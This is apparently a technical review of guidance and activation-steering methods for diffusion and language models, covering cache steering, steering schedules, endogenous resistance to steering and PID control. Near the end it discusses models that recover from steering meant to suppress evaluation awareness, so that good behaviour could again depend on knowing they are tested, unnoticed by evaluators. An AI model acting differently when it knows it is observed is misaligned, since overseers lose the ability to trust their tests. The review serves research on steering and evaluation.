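The algorithm differs from the theory in leaving the step size out of the formula for s. With λ = 6, the setting for all three image models, the formula becomes e_now + 5·e_previous. This is zero only if the gap reverses sign and grows fivefold in one step, rather than decaying exponentially. For a component that keeps its sign and is well above k, the correction subtracts k, so with k = 0.1 a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.4. A component that stays at 0.05 before correction would instead alternate between −0.05 and 0.15 after it. Control engineers call such rapid switching chattering, and Wang and colleagues warn that it occurs when k is too large.

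Their stability proof shows that

rate of change of ‖s‖ ≤ δ − k·(w − ρ√D)

Here δ bounds the drift that the correction does not control, D is the number of components, and ρ bounds how far the system's response to a correction departs from a uniform gain of w. If w exceeds ρ√D, a large enough k makes the right-hand side negative, and s reaches zero in finite time. This is a strong assumption, since with 250,000 components and w = 5, ρ would have to be below 0.01. The response depends on how the gap changes with the sample, so it would tend to weaken as the two predictions converge rather than stay near w. The proof also assumes continuous time, while a real sampler takes finite steps.

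The measured gains are consistent but modest. On 5,000 captions, sliding-mode guidance lowered FID from 21.4 to 20.0 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 27.3 to 26.4 on Flux and from 35.4 to 33.4 on Qwen-Image. CFG-Zero*, an earlier method without switching, reached 20.3, 26.9 and 35.4 on the same three models. On the video model Wan2.2, sliding-mode guidance raised the total score on a standard benchmark from 0.559 to 0.584.

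Wang and colleagues tuned λ and k for each image model but kept the default guidance scales in the main comparison. On Flux, they also varied the scale. Ordinary guidance was best at the default of 2 and quickly got worse above it, while the sliding-mode version kept improving. So at least on Flux, a better-chosen scale does not fully explain the sliding-mode version's benefit.

### Wrong strength and wrong direction

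A cap or a variable scale changes the strength of guidance along the gap, but not the gap's direction. Sliding-mode control alters the direction somewhat, because it changes large and small components by the same amount, but it has no information about what the user meant. If the gap points away from the requested content, stronger guidance makes the error worse, and repeating the guidance doesn't help unless the direction changes as the sample develops.

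Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, tested this on the video model Mochi. They raised the guidance scale from 4.5 to 9 on 400 prompts of each of three types: rare combinations such as a snowy beach, negations such as a highway with no vehicles, and events that must happen late in the clip, such as a wave flattening a sandcastle.

| Prompt type | Failure rate at 4.5 | Failure rate at 9 | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
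|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination | 47.2% | 29.7% | 54.0% | 15.2% |
| Negation | 36.5% | 40.7% | 17.1% | 16.5% |
| Late event | 49.5% | 52.7% | 32.8% | 38.6% |

The two clips for each prompt started from different random noise, so some repairs happened by chance. In a separate test, generating again at the original scale repaired 25.0% of failed negations and 27.9% of failed late events. The larger scale therefore clearly helped only with rare combinations. When Kang and Zwicker repeated the negation test three times with matched noise, the failure rate changed by −1.5 percentage points (95% interval −5.2 to +2.5), so both the apparent harm to negations and any benefit are uncertain.

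They explain these differences with a score called demand. They delete the difficult part of a prompt, so that "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" becomes "a highway at sunset", and measure how much this changes the model's prediction:

demand = ‖prediction(full) − prediction(simplified)‖ / ‖prediction(full) − prediction(no prompt)‖

The score is an average over the first quarter of the denoising steps. Among rare combinations, failed prompts had lower demand than successful ones, which suggests that the model reacted in the right direction but too weakly. The larger scale fixed 64.9% of failures with demand above 0.59 and 38.5% of those below it, although the 95% interval for this threshold is wide (0.49 to 1.14).

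Failed negations had higher demand than successful ones. Kang and Zwicker infer that the model reacts strongly to "no vehicles" but moves towards vehicles. Demand measures only the size of the reaction, so it cannot confirm the direction. Its correlation with failure on Mochi is also only 0.09. There is better evidence from NEGATE, a method that steers away from the forbidden content, which repaired 50.0% of the failed negations, about three times as many as the larger guidance scale did.

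Guidance can fail on events that happen late in a clip, because these events need a push that differs between frames. All frames of a clip belong to the same state, and the guidance scale multiplies the push on all of them equally at every denoising step. TPD, a method that treats early and late frames differently, repaired 50.5% of these failures.

Feedback Guidance would probably not correct a wrong direction either. It compares a sample with the model's own prompted prediction, so if that prediction contains vehicles, a highway full of traffic counts as a good match.

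Whether guidance pushes in the wrong direction also depends on the model. When Kang and Zwicker raised the guidance scale from 7 to 12 on CogVideoX, another video model, the failure rate fell from 38.8% to 25.5% for negations but rose from 51.8% to 71.8% for rare combinations. Of the 103 rare-combination prompts that succeeded at 7 but failed at 12, 33 produced no coherent scene at all, a sign that the guidance was too strong. The other 70 produced coherent videos that showed the common version of the scene, such as a sunrise without the requested stars.

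## Is steering a language model once as effective as steering every token?

Steering only the first few tokens of a reply often changes a language model's behaviour almost as much as steering every token, and it does less damage to the model's other abilities. Early steering works less well when the prompt is long or opposes the change. No published test has varied only the number of steered tokens, from one to all, so this conclusion rests on several partial comparisons.

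### How a push spreads

Steering at one layer can affect later tokens in two ways. The first is through the cache, because every layer above the steered one stores altered keys and values.

The layers up to and including the steered one compute their keys and values before steering is applied, so their cache entries don't change. For a fixed text, the effect of steering therefore cannot return through the cache to the layer where it began, and it can compound only over the layers above.

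To estimate the difference roughly, suppose ten layers remain, and each adds to a token's displacement a tenth of the attention-weighted average displacement of the tokens it attends to. If every token of a long reply receives a push of 1, a late token attends mostly to other late tokens and ends at 1.1^10, or about 2.6. The first steered token attends to an unsteered prompt and ends near 1. The same strength is therefore more than twice as effective late in the reply as at its start. But the growth levels off because attention weights sum to one, so the average displacement is no larger with a thousand steered tokens than with a hundred.

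Now suppose that only the first token receives the push and each later token gives the first token 5% of its attention. The later tokens end at about 0.08, so the single push would have to be about 33 times as strong to move them as far. Real layers are more complex and may cancel a push instead of adding to it.

The second route is through the text. A word chosen under steering becomes part of the input and enters at the bottom layer, so it changes later activations at the steered layer too, and the next steering push adds to that change. Unlike the route through the cache, this loop can repeat at every token. If steering towards the sea makes the model write about waves, the activations at the next token are already shifted towards the sea before steering is applied there.

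### One write to the cache

Cache steering, the method of Belitsky and colleagues, skips the repeated pushes and alters the stored key and value of one prompt token in every layer. The two changes act differently. When a later token with query q reads entry j, the entry's attention weight before normalisation is exp(q·k_j/√d), where k_j is the key and d its length. Adding c_k·S_k to the key multiplies that weight by

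exp(c_k·(q·S_k)/√d)

while adding c_v·S_v to the value adds c_v·S_v, times the entry's share of attention, to what the token reads. The effect of the value grows in proportion to its coefficient, and that of the key grows exponentially. If an entry has 5% of the attention and the exponent is 3, its share rises to 51%. At 6 it rises to 96%, and the token reads almost nothing else.

This may be why changes to keys need more care. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), another method that edits the cache, changing keys and values together at a strength of 1 reduced coherence to 27%, while changing only values improved on the baseline and kept coherence at 100%. Transformers of this kind also rotate each key according to its position, so a difference between two keys can mix content with position. Belitsky and colleagues changed both keys and values, but their best coefficients on one model were 0.3 for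 keys and 6 for values.

They used the method to make small models reason step by step. To find the vectors, they compared prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answer. They also added a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. Without it, the model would compute its first word from the last prompt token's activations, before any later token had read the altered entry.

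The table shows the percentage of correct answers for part of their comparison. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The step-by-step prompt added "Let's think step by step".

| Model and test | No steering | Step-by-step prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 74.32 | 77.13 | 74.23 | 79.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.54 | 71.57 | 68.38 | 67.17 |
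| Qwen2-0.5B, GSM8K | 17.44 | 24.94 | 23.81 | 18.04 |

Across six models and four tests, cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of 24 cases, but on GSM8K it did so for only three of the six models. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, cache steering raised the GSM8K score of only one model, by 0.2 points. The step-by-step prompt is also applied only once, and on GSM8K it beat cache steering on four of the six models.

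These results are weak evidence on whether steering once works as well as steering every token, because the two methods differ in more than how often they steer. Activation steering typically acts at one layer and cache steering at all of them, and each uses its own vectors and strengths. The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024 and 2025. Belitsky and colleagues also tested cache steering on a 70-billion-parameter model, where it raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 66.22% to 73.63%, but they report no activation steering results for that model.

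A single write may also work particularly well for a style of reasoning, since the opening words can set the style for the rest of the answer. With vectors made from reasoning by analogy, the smallest model's answers began with "Just like", and 90% kept to that style. Only 15% followed a rarer format that labels each premise in brackets. Many answers began with a bracketed phrase and then continued in ordinary prose.

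Belitsky and colleagues argue that a one-time edit avoids amplification. The edited entry itself stays fixed, but later tokens read an altered entry in every layer and store altered keys and values of their own, so some build-up remains possible. The method did tolerate different strengths in their tests. On Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge peaked at 55.0% as they varied the value coefficient and fell below 52% at coefficients above 8. The unsteered model scored 53.67%, so this small drop was enough to cancel the benefit.

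Cache steering was also faster, at about 10 milliseconds per token compared with 15 for activation steering. But it made answers longer, raising the average for Llama-3.2-3B from 160 to 285 tokens, so the whole answer was no faster than an unsteered one. Steering every token can also add little delay. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small trained module that adjusts each token's activation inside the software that serves the model. On Gemma-2-9B, it kept 96–99% of the unsteered model's throughput.

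### Fewer steered tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of schedules, keeping the vector, layer and strength the same and varying only which tokens they steered and how many. When the aim was more fearful or sad text, steering about half the tokens produced 89–92% of the effect of steering every token. That result depends on choosing the tokens well. When they could steer only a few, using their gates to pick out misaligned tokens had two to three times the effect of choosing at random.

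The choice of tokens also affected the damage. With steering against toxicity on Gemma 2 2B, the perplexity of the model's answers to ordinary instructions changed as follows:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| Half, least aligned | 24.5 |
| Half, at random | 30.2 |
| All | 41.2 |

When every token is steered, many of the interventions therefore seem to add more damage than control. But these gates keep opening throughout the reply, so the experiment supports steering occasionally rather than only once.

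Zhu and Zhu steered either the last prompt token alone or the first few tokens starting there, and compared the results with steering through the end of the reply. On OLMo 3 7B, brief steering produced most of the increase in refusals of harmful requests. Longer steering added a little more control but reduced accuracy more on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. In one example, after steering at the last prompt token, the model began its reply with "Sorry" and completed the refusal without further steering. This resembles a push across the boundary in the two-outcome process.

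The pattern was similar across four models and five tasks. Steering one token generally preserved the most ability, while steering five gave stronger control but preserved less of it. Steering every token gave the strongest control in some cases. Gradually weakening the steering gave more control on several tasks, but didn't consistently beat a short burst on both control and ability.

Two of the tasks asked for a particular format in the last line of a mathematical solution, which could be up to 4,096 tokens long. The early push still influenced that line. With a refusal, the word "Sorry" in the text could be enough to sustain the effect. A format that appears only after the reasoning is harder to explain through the text alone, so the altered cache entries are a plausible explanation. Zhu and Zhu did not separate the effects of the text and the cache. One could separate them by deleting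 the cache after the push, recomputing it from the text without steering, and checking whether the format still appears.

Their mathematical analysis suggests why steering one token can be enough. For a single attention head with all other activations fixed, they prove that under a mild condition, the last prompt token can be steered to have exactly the same effect on a later token as adding a word to the prompt. The match also holds for other later tokens whose queries differ from that token's only in certain directions. Steering more tokens tends to leave fewer such directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch between steering and prompting generally grew with the number of steered tokens, so steering every token is not simply a more reliable version of prompting.

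Parts of the experiment may favour short steering. Zhu and Zhu computed their vectors from activations at the last prompt token, where the single push acts, but full steering also applied those vectors to generated tokens. The four candidate strengths for the additive method differ by factors of ten, so each may have been too weak or too strong for full steering. An exam score can also miss damage to the writing. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that a test of instruction following missed the first loss of coherence as steering grew stronger.

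### Vectors trained for the prompt

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, argue that a vector meant for the whole text cannot be applied unchanged to the prompt, because the best direction differs between the two. They therefore trained a separate vector and strength for each set of positions. They steered a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. The table gives two scores from 0 to 2. The first measures how fully the answer includes the concept, and the second combines this with relevance and fluency.

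| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 0.97, 0.65 | 1.17, 0.86 | 1.27, 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.12, 0.54 | 1.41, 0.71 | 1.58, 0.88 |
| First two and last two of prompt | 0.82, 0.70 | 1.14, 0.92 | 1.33, 1.16 |
| First four and last four of prompt | 0.85, 0.69 | 1.09, 0.89 | 1.30, 1.13 |

Steering four tokens gave the best combined score on all three models. Steering the whole prompt imposed the concept most strongly but produced worse answers, possibly because it left no unaltered record of the request for later tokens to attend to.

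*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths that fit this explanation. On a Llama model, it tested strengths up to 80 both for the last prompt token alone and for all output tokens, but only up to 5 for all prompt tokens and 3 for the whole text. If damage depended only on the number of interventions, the model should tolerate much lower strengths when every output token is steered than when one token is. However, the experimenters chose these maximums, which are not measurements of where the model breaks down.

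Bao and colleagues then tested the steered models on math problems from a reduced version of GSM8K, using prompts of around 1,000 tokens. In these results, the first number is the percentage of correct answers and the second is the combined steering score.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Written instruction | 61.0%, 1.03 | 88.6%, 1.33 | 93.4%, 1.47 |
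| Four prompt tokens | 50.5%, 0.36 | 68.4%, 0.49 | 78.2%, 1.04 |
| Prompt and reply | 10.7%, 0.66 | 8.6%, 0.64 | 6.6%, 0.75 |

Steering every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to solve the problems. Steering only four tokens did much less harm, but it also gave less control over the answer on the two smaller models. This may be because the four altered entries compete with many more entries for attention in a longer prompt. The written instruction did best on both measures, although it too is written only once.

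Continued steering has an advantage when something in the context keeps opposing it. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the target concept, written instructions were the easiest to override, and the most resistant steering vectors were among those applied to the whole text. Weakening these vectors did not remove the tradeoff between resisting such requests and preserving the model's general ability.

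Steering every token is also a poor substitute for an instruction about one place in the text. Without the instruction in the prompt, the module in *DIAL* made Gemma-2-9B satisfy 73.1% of requirements that apply to a whole answer, such as writing in capitals, compared with 81.1% for a written instruction. For requirements that a particular word appear at a particular position, the module succeeded in 10.5% of cases, compared with 89.5% for the written instruction.

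### Steering over twenty turns

In a long conversation, steered replies accumulate in the transcript, and also in the cache if the system keeps it between turns. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They ran 30 20-turn conversations per method, steering every generated token and keeping the cache from turn to turn.

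They compared a standard vector with one of their own. The standard vector is the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Theirs leaves out directions that also vary among other concepts, such as incidental topic or style. A third group of conversations had no steering but began with a system prompt, a standing instruction to include the concept throughout. The table shows the percentage of replies that a language model judged to be at least partly on-concept, at least fairly fluent, or both. Each figure is an average over the first or last three turns.

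| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenos and colleagues' vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Standard vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

Repeated steering with the standard vector keeps the concept as frequent at the end of the text as at the start, but this much steering makes the writing collapse into repetition. The system prompt, which is given only once, leaves the writing intact, but its influence fades. A reminder might correct this.

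Repetition alone cannot explain the collapse, because the better vector was applied just as often and lost far less fluency. The steering strength may have contributed, since Xenos and colleagues chose it by performance on the first turn, and a weaker push might have lasted longer. Their vector's final lead over the system prompt is also uncertain. Each percentage comes from 90 replies, and a nine-point gap between samples of that size could easily be chance.

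The experiment does not show how much of the collapse came through the cache. Repetitive text makes more repetition likely even in an unsteered model, so the transcript alone might have caused it. Recomputing the cache without steering before each turn would separate the two causes. The experiment also had no group steered only at the start of the conversation, so nobody yet knows whether the effect of steering once would fade over twenty turns, as the system prompt's effect did.

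If build-up is the problem, pushing less when the state is already on target should reduce it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes such a rule, which raises a token's alignment to a set level if that alignment is below a threshold and otherwise leaves the token unchanged.

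## Can a model correct itself while steering continues?

Even under constant steering, a language model occasionally interrupts itself, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the question. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. In their tests, it was rare and occurred almost entirely in one model. Researchers can count these recoveries because they appear in the text, unlike re-derivation in a looped model, which happens in the hidden state.

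### Restarts under steering

The experiment used 38 practical requests, such as explaining how to add fractions or organise a closet. While the model answered, McKenzie and colleagues pushed its activations towards an unrelated concept at every generated token, using directions from sparse autoencoder features. They excluded features that were active in normal answers to the same prompt. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognise an abstract concept as off-topic.

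Some concepts need stronger steering than others, so McKenzie and colleagues set the strength separately for each, aiming for a level at which the model's first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started over, for example with "Wait, that's not right". A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

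In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered toward the concept of body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, but the second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and recovered in less than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. First attempts averaged a score of 30, and most were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so perhaps a third needed no correction. The recovery rate among those that did is therefore somewhat higher than 3.8%.

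The effect does not depend on autoencoder features. With directions computed from Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses (95% interval 2.0–6.5%).

### Why recovery peaks at intermediate strength

If a model restarts only after it has drifted off topic, the recovery rate is a product of three probabilities:

P(recovery) = P(drift) · P(restart, given drift) · P(improvement, given restart)

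Self-correction is most frequent at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering rarely causes drift, so there is little to correct. Very strong steering nearly always causes drift, but it also makes the text so repetitive or incoherent that the model can't restart or write a better second attempt.

McKenzie and colleagues tested ten steering strengths on Llama-3.3-70B. Restarts peaked at 2.7% and recoveries at 1.0%, both at strengths slightly below the calibrated one. These rates are lower than in the main experiment, plausibly because each setting applied the same strength to every concept, which was too strong for some and too weak for others. With about 226 responses at each strength, the peaks represent roughly six restarts and two recoveries, too few to show exactly where either peak lies.

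### A disturbance that has ended

A steered model might restart its answer because it reads its own off-topic text or because it detects the steering. To separate these causes, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers into new runs without steering. The model then continued each answer as if it had written the beginning itself.

| Llama-3.3-70B run | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
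|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 off-topic characters | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, same prompts | 2–3% | About 50% |

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The table is also the closest available comparison between a one-time disturbance and a continuing one. Multiplying its two columns gives recovery in about 7–13% of unsteered runs but only 1–1.5% of steered runs.

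The difference in restart rates is probably exaggerated. The test required prompts that had produced long off-topic answers, which excluded those on which the steered model had corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model restarted in 7.4% of responses, about as often as the unsteered model did after 500 characters. The difference in how often restarts improved the answer is more reliable, because restarts often failed in the main experiment as well, with only about half leading to a better answer.

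The test also doesn't compare one push with many. A new run computes its KV cache from the text without steering, so it removes both the altered cache entries and the later pushes. Turning off the steering partway through an answer would keep those entries and show how much they hinder recovery.

### Staying on topic after a restart

On-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely, which could be enough to keep a steered answer on track after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recoveries, scoring only the text that followed:

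| Text scored, all under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no helpful text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The supplied passage was as long as the text the model wrote after restarting. It accounts for about 22 of the 46 points by which the model's own text beat the unaided answer. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. An explicit correction may be more helpful context than ordinary on-topic text, the restart may activate internal mechanisms that oppose the push, or the model may use the push as information about what to avoid.

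Selection could also explain part of this gap. The 447 cases are by definition those where the second attempt was better, while the continuations of the supplied passage include both good and bad results. A fairer test would generate several steered continuations from each restart phrase and score them all.

The sampler may also contribute. McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared slightly less likely. It penalises off-topic words after a real detour, but on-topic words after a clean passage. If the penalty was active in this test, it would have favoured the model's own text even if the model did not resist steering.

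### What changes the restart rate

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features in Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to restarts. They took unsteered answers to the 38 prompts, shuffled them so that each answer followed the wrong prompt, and found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They then removed these features during steering. The table compares this ablation with a random one and with an added instruction telling the model to stop and return to the topic if it notices itself drifting.

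| Condition, all with steering | Restarted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Self-monitoring instruction | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by a quarter. The random features were about as active as the selected ones, so the reduction is not a general effect of ablation. The model's first attempts scored about the same in all three cases, so having less to correct does not explain the drop in restarts.

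However, three quarters of the restarts remained. The 26 features are also not a simple detector of off-topic text, since eight of them were more active when the answer matched the prompt. On 20 new prompts, with about 239 responses per condition, removing those eight reduced the number of restarts from 23 to 11, removing the other 18 reduced it to 13, and removing all 26 reduced it to 14. These counts suggest that both groups contribute, but they are too small to show which contributes more.

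The self-monitoring instruction quadrupled the restart rate, but about half of the restarts still failed to improve the answer. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the instruction may make restart phrases more common without engaging any existing monitoring mechanism.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Each training example contained an off-topic start, an admission of the mistake and then an answer to the question. The model learned only from the correction, so that it would not learn to digress. A larger share of these examples led to more restarts, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. None of this training took place under steering. Training under steering might have taught the model to write a better second attempt while still being steered.

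### Noticing a push and resisting it

To recover, a model has to detect that something is wrong and then produce a better answer while the cause is still present. The runs with copied text show that a model can detect a problem from the text alone. Models can also detect a change in their activations when the text contains no clue.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed three models ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked which one had changed. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model had no text of its own to read. The three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, named the right position in 44–66% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates would probably be lower for arbitrary concepts, because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had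 located best in earlier trials.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) directly compared brief and continued steering in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They told Qwen3-235B that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. The model reported an injection about as often when steering stopped at the end of the prompt as when it continued through the reply. But with steering at the later layers, the model mentioned the injected concept much less often if steering had stopped. Continued steering therefore had little effect on whether the model reported an injection, and mainly made it talk about the concept.

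Some of the steered model's reports of an injected thought may reflect a tendency to agree with odd suggestions. At one setting, the model also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. Claims of an injected thought were more common, and none occurred in the 30 unsteered trials.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests that such reports could come from a mechanism that responds to unexpected activations. Models never encounter injected concepts in training, so this mechanism would have to have developed for another purpose.

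Better detection does not by itself make a model harder to steer. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report a vector added at the last token of the prompt. They then steered five of these models towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions:

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered to wrong answer, original model | Steered to wrong answer, trained model |
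|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after fine-tuning, but this does not mean that noticing steering makes a model give in to it. Strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent answer does not count as the targeted wrong one. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. The fine-tuning also did some general damage. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%.

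Rivera and Africa infer that the signal that produces the report does not feed back to cancel the steering. They suggest training models to answer correctly despite steering, but it is unclear whether a model can learn this and still detect injections reliably.

### Model size, training and silent recovery

Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model that McKenzie and colleagues tested, but its higher recovery rate may not be due to its size. The five models also differ in architecture and training, and the steering acted at different relative depths. In Llama-3.3-70B it acted 41% of the way through the network, which left 47 layers to counteract it. In the other models it acted 48–62% of the way through, which left only 13 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. McKenzie and colleagues chose the earlier layer for the large model partly because recovery was easier to interpret there, and they acknowledge that this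 could bias the comparison.

Training can change whether a model detects steering, even when the model's size stays the same. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B at successive stages of training. After pretraining, and again after fine-tuning on example answers, the model often reported injections that had not happened. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, false reports almost disappeared while some correct ones remained. The experiments tested whether the model detected steering when asked, so they do not show that the same training would produce spontaneous restarts.

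The smaller models may also recover without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect gradual returns to the topic with a second automatic judge, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to responses that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10. The 3.8% figure therefore covers only announced recoveries and cannot establish which model resists steering best overall.

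No independent group appears to have repeated the restart experiment on newer models. The closest test is in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post that asked Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them towards "owl". The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two further questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the range of useful steering strengths again narrowed as model size increased. The post suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make a false answer harder to impose even if the models do not monitor or correct themselves.

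### Consequences for harmful and beneficial steering

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that resistance to steering could protect a model from someone who manipulates its activations to cause harm, and that a self-monitoring instruction might be an easy way to strengthen that protection. They add that the same resistance could weaken steering that developers use to make a model safer, because the model cannot distinguish beneficial interventions from harmful ones.

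Self-correction could undermine safety tests that rely on steering. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, used steering to suppress a model's recognition that it was being tested, so that it behaved as it would in normal use. If a model recovered from the steering during a test, its good behaviour might again depend on knowing that it was being tested. The evaluator would have no warning of this if the model recovered without an explicit restart.

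Both consequences remain hypothetical, since McKenzie and colleagues steered towards irrelevant topics rather than harmful behaviour or greater honesty. Steering towards body positions produces an obvious mismatch with a question about probability, but steering that changes an answer's honesty may leave it fluent and on topic, with no visible error to trigger a restart.

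## Can feedback control reduce steering error without overshoot?

Llama-3.3-70B rarely corrected itself by restarting. An outside controller can attempt a correction at every step by measuring the state, comparing it with a target and using the difference to set the next intervention. In a simple process, this can remove the error without overshoot if the controller's settings are suitable. The evidence for language models is weaker, partly because the best-known method, PID Steering, never measures the run it steers.

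### Proportional control

The simplest controller pushes in proportion to the remaining error:

s(t+1) = a·s(t) + k·(r − s(t))

Here r is the target and k is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to each unit of error. Suppose that a = 0.9, r = 1 and the state starts at 0. Collecting the terms in s(t) gives

s(t+1) = (a − k)·s(t) + k·r

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the resting point by a − k. The state settles only if |a − k| is below 1, which here means a gain between −0.1 and 1.9. Setting s(t+1) equal to s(t) gives the resting point s* and the error that remains there, known as the steady-state error:

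s* = k·r/(1 − a + k) and r − s* = (1 − a)·r/(1 − a + k)

| Gain k | a − k | First five steps | Resting point | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.78, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.50, 0.60, 1.14, 0.82, 1.01 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 2.00, −0.20, 2.22, −0.44, 2.49 | None | Grows |

An error remains because the process removes a tenth of the state at every step. Holding the state at 1 takes a constant push of 0.1, but a proportional controller pushes only while there is an error. A higher gain leaves a smaller error, but above 0.9 it also makes the state oscillate. Even a gain just under 1.9 would leave an error of about 0.05.

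With a constant push of 0.1 and no measurement, the process settles exactly at the target only if a is 0.9. If a is 0.8, it settles at 0.5, while the controller with a gain of 0.5 brings it to 0.714. Feedback is therefore most useful when nobody knows exactly how the process will respond.

### Integral and derivative terms

A PID controller adds two terms to the proportional one:

u(t) = k·e(t) + k_i·q(t) + k_d·(e(t) − e(t−1))

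Here e(t) = r − s(t) is the error and q(t) is the sum of all earlier errors. The integral term, k_i·q(t), removes a constant error because q keeps changing until the error is zero. The term then supplies the push of 0.1 that holds the state at the target, so q must end at 0.1/k_i.

This requirement also explains the overshoot. The first error is 1, so q equals 1 after one step. If k_i = 0.3, q then has to fall to 0.33, which it can do only while the state is above the target. If k_i = 0.05, q has to rise to 2, and with k = 0.5 the error halves at every step and never changes sign.

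The derivative term pushes against rapid change. The next table shows its effect with k = 0.5 throughout.

| k_i | k_d | Highest value | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.106 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.128 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.490 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.432 | 1 |

The derivative term lowers the peak at k_i = 0.3 but raises it slightly at k_i = 0.1, because slowing the approach to the target gives q more time to grow. When k_i is 0.6 or higher, a controller without the derivative term never settles.

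The setting that avoids overshoot depends on the process. With k_i = 0.05 and no derivative term, the state peaks at 1.148 if a is 1 instead of 0.9.

### PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues apply these terms to language models, treating layers as the steps. They define the error as the average difference between activations with and without a desired property, which is also the usual steering vector. Activation Addition, a standard method, adds a multiple of this vector at each layer, so the push is proportional to the error. Another method, Mean-AcT, can compute the difference layer by layer, with the pushes at earlier layers already applied. Nguyen and colleagues classify both methods, and ablation, as proportional control.

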